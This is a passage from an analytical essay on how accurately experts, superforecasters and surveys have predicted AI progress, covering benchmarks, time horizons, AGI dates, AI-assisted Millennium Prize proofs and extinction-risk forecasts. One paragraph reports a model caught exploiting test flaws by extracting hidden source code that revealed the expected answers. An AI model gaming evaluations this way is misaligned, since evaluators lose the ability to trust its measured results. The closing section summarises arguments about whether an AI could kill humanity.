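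Some forecasts still show slow growth in spending, however. Global private investment in AI was $130 billion in 2024, according to the data series that LEAP uses, and the median expert expected it to reach $260 billion in 2030. That is about 12% growth a year, close to the top of the superforecasters' range for training costs in 2022. The series excludes a great deal, including companies' spending on their own research and data centres, so it wouldn't reflect a boom in those.

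### Accuracy on the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, FRI could score 38 of the XPT's questions, on AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the gap between the median forecaster and one at the 57th percentile, and the difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or around the 3rd percentile.

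The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI benchmarks but not overall, partly because they made larger errors on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, which was 1.7 times the superforecasters' median forecast and 2.1 times the experts'. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

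In both fields, the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The two fields had different experts, so the same few optimists can't account for both results. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot of their own field, or perhaps superforecasters tend to predict little change, but two fields are too few to tell. The two groups' equal overall accuracy partly reflects errors that cancelled out across the fields, so it is a poor guide to which group to believe about AI.

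Neither group's individual forecasters beat the no-change baseline or the trend-extrapolation baseline. When FRI took the median of everyone's forecasts, accuracy improved by more than five times the largest gap between groups. But there is only weak evidence that the combined forecasts beat the no-change baseline, and they did not beat trend extrapolation.

These comparisons pool all subjects, including many where little changed, so they don't show that a no-change rule would have beaten the forecasters on AI. The forecasters' failure to beat trend extrapolation is more informative, because participants had often argued that trends in AI would slow.

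### Four surprises or one

The four AI results in the table above favour the experts, but it is easy to overstate by how much. If the results were independent, an observer could multiply the ratios in the last column:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

Someone who started out favoring neither group would then put the odds that the experts had the better forecasts at 65 to 1, well above the 20 to 1 threshold used earlier. Without the olympiad, the odds would be about 17 to 1, just below the threshold.

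But the results were probably not independent, since general improvements in language models raised scores on all of these tests. In the extreme case, one surprise accounts for all four results, and the evidence is a single ratio from the table, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. In an intermediate case, with an average correlation of 0.5, the formula for the effective number of questions implies that four results would carry as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and the odds would be about 5 to 1.

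All of these figures treat each result as a yes-or-no event. A stricter comparison would use the whole distribution that each person gave. The experts' lead on AI still seems real, but it is much less decisive than 65 to 1, and nearly all the forecasters predicted too low.

### Benchmark forecasts before and after the XPT

Skilled forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores before the XPT. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks from the forecasting company Hypermind. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH to rise from 7% to about 13% by June 2022, but it reached about 50%. They expected 57% on MMLU, and the best model scored 67.5%. Their forecasts were close on a video-recognition benchmark and slightly too high on a test of how well image classifiers resist pictures altered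 to fool them. The MATH result came out in the month the XPT began, so XPT participants had a recent warning about the same benchmark.

Another group of forecasters did better a few years later. AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, surveyed people between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025 on where they expected AI to stand at the end of 2025. The survey had 421 respondents (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The medians and results below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

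| Measure | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
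| Americans who call technology the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified, too low on OSWorld, and far too low on Cybench. Epoch read the respondents' explanations and found that many had not extended the existing trend, or had assumed that AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores in hacking.

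While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score to 71.7%. Anyone who answered after that had much less progress left to predict. The respondents also differed from the groups in the XPT and LEAP. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to be better and cheaper than human workers at every task by 2030. That half was no more accurate than the rest, so high expectations in a year of rapid progress may not explain the group's good results.

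The AI companies' revenue was nearly twice the median forecast, even though the respondents were one of the most bullish groups anyone has surveyed. Part of the error came from the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was out of date by the end of 2024, when the true total was about $6.4 billion. Respondents also underestimated growth. Tripling was at the high end of the growth rates they mentioned and would have raised revenue from $6.4 billion to only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year. Cotra, who came third in the survey, concluded in a review of her own forecasts that she had been much too low on revenue, though somewhat too high on benchmarks.

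The survey also included three event-like questions about whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers posed by its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score of these medians is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are a small sample, and a company's decision about its own ratings is an unusual sort of event, but the same people had been much better at forecasting benchmarks.

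The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff, who are known for expecting very rapid progress, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 forecasters. They did particularly well on Cybench, but made their worst errors on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they overestimated progress. The project and AI Digest opened a second survey for 2026, on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI helps people with their work. It closed to entries on January 25, and its questions run to the end of the year.

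### METR's time horizon

Several recent forecasts use the *time horizon*, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff find out how long skilled people take to complete each of a set of tasks, mainly in software. They then run an AI model on each task six times and fit a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80%. A model with an 80% time horizon of two hours should succeed four times out of five on tasks that take a person two hours, though the model usually finishes much faster.

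In April and May 2026, LEAP participants forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, about twice the previous record and close to the experts' median for the end of the year.

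The forecasts look less careless when compared with the long-run trend, which the experts' and superforecasters' medians almost exactly matched. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April would reach about 3.4 hours by the end of December. But progress had recently been faster. At one doubling every four months, the horizon would reach about 6.4 hours, and this recent trend predicted the outcome better.

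The same participants also forecast when the 80% time horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, contrary to the usual pattern. The experts' two medians also imply an oddly sharp slowdown. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours during 2030 would mean a doubling time of about two and a half to three years, several times longer than any in the series so far.

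METR has found it increasingly hard to measure the time horizons of recent models. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warns that METR's fitted curve is very sensitive to how models do on easy tasks, and that other reasonable curves could as much as double recent models' 80% horizons. The task suite then had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Cheating is another difficulty. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it exploiting flaws in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

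In November METR published results from a new set of longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The rest of the title says that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. He doesn't give a success rate for the working week, so his figure can't be compared directly with the LEAP forecasts. But if the 80% horizon had grown at that pace since May, it would have passed 10 hours by late November. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, it would have been nearly 6 hours. At either pace, the LEAP medians for the end of 2026 look much too low.

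*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives a much higher number but argues against taking it seriously. A reconstruction from models' scores on other benchmarks puts the longest 80% time horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1. On tasks that employees give to AI at work, however, Naam finds 80% horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. LEAP participants were forecasting METR's measure, so this objection doesn't make their forecasts more accurate. But a forecaster could be too low on that measure and still be right to doubt that AI was becoming useful so quickly.

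### Whether forecasts are still too low

Other LEAP forecasts have also been too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. However, the test had only 15 problems, so each one was worth almost 7 percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a reader of FRI's post pointed out that four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total.

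The forecasting error on FrontierMath is more striking. The median expert forecast a score of 75% for 2030 on the benchmark's first three tiers of difficulty, and only 23% of experts expected 90% or more. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the fourth and hardest tier.

However, a record score can rise but never fall, so a forecast for 2030 can turn out to be too low in 2026, but no one can know it was too high until 2030. The LEAP forecasts that people can already check therefore include underestimates but leave out any overestimates. A fair test needs questions that have all reached their due dates. The XPT's AI benchmark questions have, and the forecasts were too low. The questions in AI Digest's 2025 survey have too. Forecasts there were too high on some benchmarks and too low on others, while revenue was far above the median forecast and public concern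 was far below it.

Cotra had learned to expect rapid progress, but she still underestimated it in her January forecast for 2026, and may have overcorrected in March. In January, her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, was 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already thought this much too low, because METR had put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours) with ten months of the year left. Her new guess was more than 100 hours. If the working week that Faisal reports is also a 50% horizon, the record was about 40 hours in late November, and at one doubling every 3.6 months it would reach a little over 50 hours by the end of December. Her January median would then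 be about half the actual figure, and her March guess about double it.

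## When a capability will arrive

To forecast an arrival date, someone has to judge both how fast an ability is growing and how much of it counts as arrival. If the growth is exponential, the time left is:

time to arrival = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present level)

For example, METR's longest 80% time horizon was about 3.1 hours in May 2026. Suppose a capability arrives once the horizon reaches either a working month or a working year. The table uses the long-run doubling time of seven months and the more recent one of four months.

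| Threshold | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | June 2029 | October 2031 |

All four dates are projected from the same measurement, but the earliest and latest are three and a half years apart. Reaching a working year takes 9.3 doublings from that measurement, so each month of error in the doubling time moves the date by 9.3 months. Doubling the threshold delays the date by one doubling time.

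The more slowly a score rises, the larger the error in the date that results from a given error in the level. If a score rises by two points a year, a forecaster who is wrong by ten points about the level is wrong by five years about the date.

The threshold can be the harder part to pin down. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes an "automated coder" as an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their model originally predicted when this would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons. But they acknowledge that it is unclear what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether the growth of time horizons will itself speed up, which can lead to vastly different dates.

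Different growth rates alone can move a date by decades. In 2020 Cotra modelled when developers could afford enough computation to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Her model gave about a 46% chance by 2050. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar kept Cotra's estimates of the computation required but replaced some of her other inputs with the XPT superforecasters' forecasts. The chance by 2050 fell to about 20%. The superforecasters' low forecasts for spending and chips, which turned out to be wrong, moved the median date back by about 30 years, to around 2080.

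### Dates from the XPT and LEAP

Forecasters in the XPT predicted when a single AI system would first be able to do all four of the following: pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to identify it as an AI, answer questions well across many fields, do well on interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play.

The median superforecaster said 2060, 38 years from 2022, and the median AI expert said 2046, 24 years from 2022. A superforecaster who assumed progress about 1.6 times as fast would reach the experts' date. Both groups were very unsure. Superforecasters' typical 90% interval ran from 2035 to 2120, and the AI experts' from 2029 to 2100.

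Participants disagreed about whether the trend would continue. Those who expected AI early pointed to recent progress and to scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with more data and computation. Others replied that a few good years were a poor guide to several decades, or that training data would run out. Participants also disagreed about how hard it would be to reach the threshold for advanced AI. Some thought the last part of the problem would be much harder than the rest, or that AI would struggle to generalise. Others answered that DeepMind's Gato, a model that could do many different tasks, already generalised impressively. Some arguments concerned wars, deliberate slowdowns and catastrophes, which can't be forecast by extending a trend. Anyone forecasting a date for advanced AI has to take all of these into account.

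Four months of discussion seem to have made superforecasters agree more and AI experts agree less. The standard deviation of the superforecasters' median dates fell by 38%, while that of the AI experts' rose by 35%. On a related question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed, the spread fell by 42% among superforecasters and rose by 207% among AI experts.

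However, only nine AI experts gave dates, and only five answered the Bostrom question. If nine dates were spaced five years apart from 2030 to 2070, moving the last one to 2090 would raise the standard deviation by 33%. One expert's change of mind could therefore account for nearly all of the reported increase in spread. The narrowing of the superforecasters' dates is better evidence because more than 30 of them answered, but it can't show whether they had learned from each other or were just following the group.

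LEAP asked about AGI in April and May 2026, using a different definition. The AI had to be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it also had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Participants first estimated the probability that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming that it did. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median probability of 80% for both experts and superforecasters. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

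These years apply only if the panel eventually agrees, so they are earlier than they would be if they included the 20% chance that it never does. An expert who gives the median answers sees an 80% chance that the panel ever agrees and, if it does, a 25% chance that this happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. This expert's overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, in about 2057, which is a better year than 2050 to compare with the XPT's medians.

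Superforecasters now give an earlier date than experts, the reverse of the order in 2022. This reversal means little, because the three-year gap is small next to the 26 years between the median expert's own 25th and 75th percentiles, and because the two studies used different definitions and different experts. It is more interesting that the gap shrank from 14 years to three, and answers to a question that LEAP repeated suggest that some of this narrowing is real.

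That question asked how large AI's impact will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, nine months apart, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The gap between the two groups about halved, and in this case the wording and the people were the same both times.

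### How wording changes the answer

After the XPT, its organisers sent participants a survey with more questions about advanced AI. The answers varied greatly depending on how advanced AI was defined. The first two rows below come from the tournament and the last two from the later survey, which had more respondents (78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts).

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
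|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of an AI that meets the four criteria | 2060 | 2046 |
| Chance that Bostrom says AGI exists by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Chance by 2070 of cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or has a comparable economic effect | 13% | 20% |
| Chance by 2070 of a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15% | 3.8% | 15% |

The superforecasters' answers are consistent with each other, because an AI could pass a Turing test and write good code in 2060 and still be far from replacing most workers in 2070. But readers would get a very different impression of the superforecasters' views from a headline that they expect "advanced AI by 2060" than from one that they see a 13% chance of AGI by 2070.

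Other answers are harder to reconcile. Hadshar reports that the median AI expert gave a 15% chance of 15% growth by 2070, but only a 5% chance by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the median for 2100 could not have been lower if every respondent had been consistent. Superforecasters made the same mistake, with medians of 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, while 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, which means by 2072. For experts of all kinds, the figures were 36% and 61%. The organisers offered no reward for accuracy in this survey, and people may have answered quickly.

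The AI Impacts surveys contain a large inconsistency. Grace and her colleagues asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for all occupations should be no later than the date for all tasks. In the 2022 survey, however, the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2060 for all tasks and in 2164 for all occupations, a gap of 104 years. In 2023 the dates were 2047 and 2116, a gap of 69 years.

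Each researcher answered only one of the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But Grace and her colleagues assigned the questions at random to thousands of people, so the two groups should have held similar views. One possible cause of the difference is that the respondents who forecast all occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them how much those jobs involve. People also tend to give later dates when they estimate the probability of a milestone by a given year than when they estimate the year for a given probability.

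The dates also moved a great deal between surveys. The forecast for all tasks was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey, and 2047 in the 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The forecast for all occupations moved 48 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Both of those surveys had large samples, so a change of respondents seems unlikely to explain so big a shift on its own.

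Most AI researchers seem to work out a date only when someone asks, and the wording of the question affects how they do it. A median of 2047 is therefore weak evidence that the capability will arrive around 2047, and a ten-year gap between two groups means little if they answered different questions. Changes in the answers to the same question are more informative. From 2022 to 2023, researchers moved both dates earlier.

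### Capabilities that have already arrived

In the XPT, the median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median AI expert expected it in 2030. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, which both groups had thought very unlikely to happen so soon. The experts' median forecast was about five years too late, even though they made it only three years before the result.

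Forecasters made a similar error about biology. In a 2025 study of AI and biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most didn't expect this until after 2030. Within months, testing indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already done it. As with the cost of GPT-4, many of the forecasters seem to have been wrong about what AI could already do, as well as how fast it would improve.

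Results for the older AI Impacts milestones are more mixed. Researchers in the 2016 survey expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by about 2026, and ChatGPT could do so by the end of 2022. They expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam competition, a very hard undergraduate mathematics exam, by around 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a model that scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90. But the same researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, and no robot could do so by then.

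The laundry example matters because a list of surprises will overrepresent forecast dates that were too late. Capabilities that arrive early, like record benchmark scores, are noticed sooner than those that arrive late. Still, the olympiad and virology errors were large, and researchers had chosen both questions before anyone knew the answers.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven unsolved problems and offered $1 million for each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. In August and September of that year, LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, another of the problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Experts disagreed widely about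 both 2030 and 2040. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least 50%, while another quarter gave 10% or less.

AI solved one a year later. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they can, because a smooth flow can develop a singularity in finite time. The company's mathematicians directed 10,000 AI agents that worked autonomously on the problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

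On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed. The journalist Kai Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, with no conventional paper in English. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

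Neither proof has settled the LEAP question. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so. Clay requires publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years after publication. If AI only assisted, five specialists must also agree that its contribution was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI.

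The waiting period makes a "yes" by the end of 2027 all but impossible, since someone would have had to publish the solution by the end of 2025. Mayland noticed this and gave 2% for 2027. Some other panelists also noticed, but the median expert still gave 10%. These forecasts will get excellent Brier scores, 0.0004 for 2% and 0.01 for 10%, even though AI had solved two of the problems by then. A panelist who gave 10% because they thought AI was hopeless at deep mathematics will get the same score as one who gave 10% because of the waiting period.

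The 2030 question is still open. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and the institute awarded the prize in 2010. With a similar delay, the prizes for the 2026 proofs would come in about 2033, too late for 2030 but well before 2040. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* shows that the institute still listed both problems as "active" in late November. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of December 4, 2026, the institute called the Riemann announcement a moment of enormous historic significance, but said that the proof would be arduous for humans to understand and defended its unhurried evaluation.

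The experts' medians rose from 20% in 2030 to 60% in 2040, so a straight line between the two reaches 50% in about 2037 or 2038. If they allowed seven years for checking, as with Poincaré, they expected the solution itself in about 2030 or 2031, four or five years later than it came. If they allowed only the minimum of two years, their forecast was about nine years too late. These estimates are rough, but the forecasts look too late even with seven years allowed for checking.

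Panelists with high forecasts often cited as strong evidence a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He had said that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later reported to be Navier–Stokes, perhaps within a year and a half. Panelists with low forecasts mostly dismissed the statement or didn't mention it. One expert with a low forecast cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of the problems. Mayland said Hassabis's statement was the biggest influence on his own forecasts of 40% by 2030, about twice the median, and 80% by 2040. Hassabis was nearly right about the date, though a rival company solved one of the problems first.

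Hassabis had made an unusually specific claim about work under way in his own company, so his case does not show that forecasters should always trust AI executives. Laboratory leaders have made much broader claims that human-level or superhuman AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029. Murphy and colleagues found that most LEAP experts rejected those claims, and nobody can say yet who is right.

Metaculus users did not expect a solution any sooner. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is also about a Millennium problem, but the AI must do more than assist, and the result must be published in a peer-reviewed journal. At one point the median forecast was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance that this would happen before 2030. Only 17 people had made forecasts. A journal may also take years to review such a proof, so the forecasts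 depend on publishing time as well as on when an AI solves the problem.

### Metaculus and the AI Futures Project

Metaculus has two questions about when AGI will arrive, usually called the weak and strong versions. When the XPT closed on October 31, 2022, the community medians were 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for strong. The median superforecaster in the XPT said 2060. The XPT's four criteria are harder to meet than the weak version's and easier than the strong version's, so a superforecaster who agreed with Metaculus would have given a date between 2028 and 2040. Some XPT participants knew about the Metaculus forecasts and discounted them, arguing that forecasts on the site were too optimistic about AI.

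Skilled forecasters outside the XPT also expected AGI much sooner than its superforecasters did. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030 and 63% by 2050. The XPT's superforecasters had given a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030. Samotsvety defined AGI differently, as an AI that could pass a demanding Turing test, but that hardly seems enough to explain a gap of 30 percentage points. Forecasters with good records on geopolitical questions evidently can still disagree about when AGI will arrive.

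By the end of 2024, the Metaculus median for strong AGI had moved from 2040 to about 2031 in a little over two years. The strong version also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. A forecaster who expects language models to improve quickly could still give a late date because of the robot, so the median may reflect expectations about robotics as much as expectations about the kind of AI most people have in mind.

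The AI Futures Project has revised its dates even more often. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%, which, counting from April 2025, would have the takeoff run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. The increase of ten percentage points brings the end of the takeoff forward by about half a year.

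Their other forecasts also moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project moved its dates only slightly earlier in August, then made a much larger change in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

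The main cause was an estimate from METR that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They extrapolated from the new evidence in several ways and got dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028.

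That range is fairly narrow, but the methods share much of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At 1.3 times, AI would be adding little, and much of the case for 2027 would disappear. The project published quickly because it considered the matter urgent. It warned that its modelling could contain errors, but thought they were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

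Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. The median answers of LEAP's experts imply only about a 20% chance that most of the panel will agree by 2039 that AGI exists. Wording can't explain much of this difference, because LEAP's definition requires AI to beat only a 90th-percentile professional, not the best experts. LEAP does add a cost limit and require a majority of the panel to agree, and its experts answered six months earlier, before the METR estimate. But those differences would have to account for a gap of more than a decade, so most of the disagreement is probably about how fast AI will improve.

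## Disagreement about AI catastrophe

The XPT's organisers also asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. They defined a catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which would now be over 800 million people. Extinction included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Hadshar gives the median forecasts of the 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts who answered.

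| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' probability ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 6.8 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

The AI experts gave the higher forecast every time. The gap between the two groups grows from 0.3 percentage points for a catastrophe by 2030 to almost 10 points for one by 2100, but the ratio of their forecasts falls from 35 to less than 6.

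Neither pattern deserves much weight. A gap in percentage points almost has to grow over longer periods, because the risk accumulates. The ratio of 200 for extinction by 2030 comes from comparing 1 in a million with 1 in 5,000, and few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between probabilities this small.

Dividing each group's extinction forecast by its catastrophe forecast gives a rough idea of how likely the group thought a catastrophe was to kill nearly everyone. For 2100, the results are fairly close, at 18% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts. Most of the disagreement about extinction by 2100 was therefore about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all. For 2050, the results are further apart, at 4% and 22%, so the superforecasters seem to have thought that an early catastrophe would usually stop well short of extinction.

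Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) found that 7 of 163 participants put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero. Another participant later recalled putting it at 22%.

### Nuclear war, disease and asteroids

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but a fifth as likely to cause extinction (0.074% against 0.38%). Their median forecasts imply that about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about one in six AI catastrophes. They were much less worried about AI than the experts were, but still considered it the most likely cause of extinction.

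Karger said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris that experts on nuclear weapons gave about a 0.5% chance of nuclear extinction by 2100. That is less than half a percentage point above the superforecasters' figure, while the gap on AI was 2.6 points. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. But the nuclear experts' figure is about seven times the superforecasters', and the AI experts' is about eight times, so the disagreement about extinction from AI was hardly unusual when measured as a ratio.

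FRI left engineered diseases out of the main tournament because its funders worried that discussing them could spread dangerous information. It asked about both engineered and natural diseases in a survey afterwards. The superforecasters gave a 0.8% chance of a catastrophe from an engineered disease by 2100 and 1% from a natural one. For extinction, the figures were 0.01% and 0.0018%. Hadshar gives no expert medians for disease, so these forecasts can't be used to compare superforecasters with experts.

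The groups did agree about the risk of extinction from asteroids, solar flares and other causes outside human control, which both put at about 0.004% by 2100. This counts against an explanation Karger had wondered about, that experts were simply more worried about everything, perhaps because they were worse at handling small probabilities. Extinction by asteroid is as much a one-off event as extinction by AI, but scientists can estimate the asteroid risk from a record of impacts going back millions of years. Agreement here depended on whether forecasters had a usable history, which is also what separates trend-like from event-like questions.

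Even the superforecasters' numbers are imprecise. They gave a 1% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, but their medians for AI, nuclear weapons, disease and natural causes add up to only 0.47%. Medians don't have to sum to the total, and some forecasters may have had other causes in mind, but the gap of about half a percentage point is larger than their forecast for AI.

### What the participants argued about

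Hadshar summarises the arguments that the XPT's teams recorded. Participants who thought extinction unlikely often pointed to the logistics of killing everyone. Millions of people live in remote places, and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. People would also defend themselves, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. An AI that wanted more resources could look for them in space.

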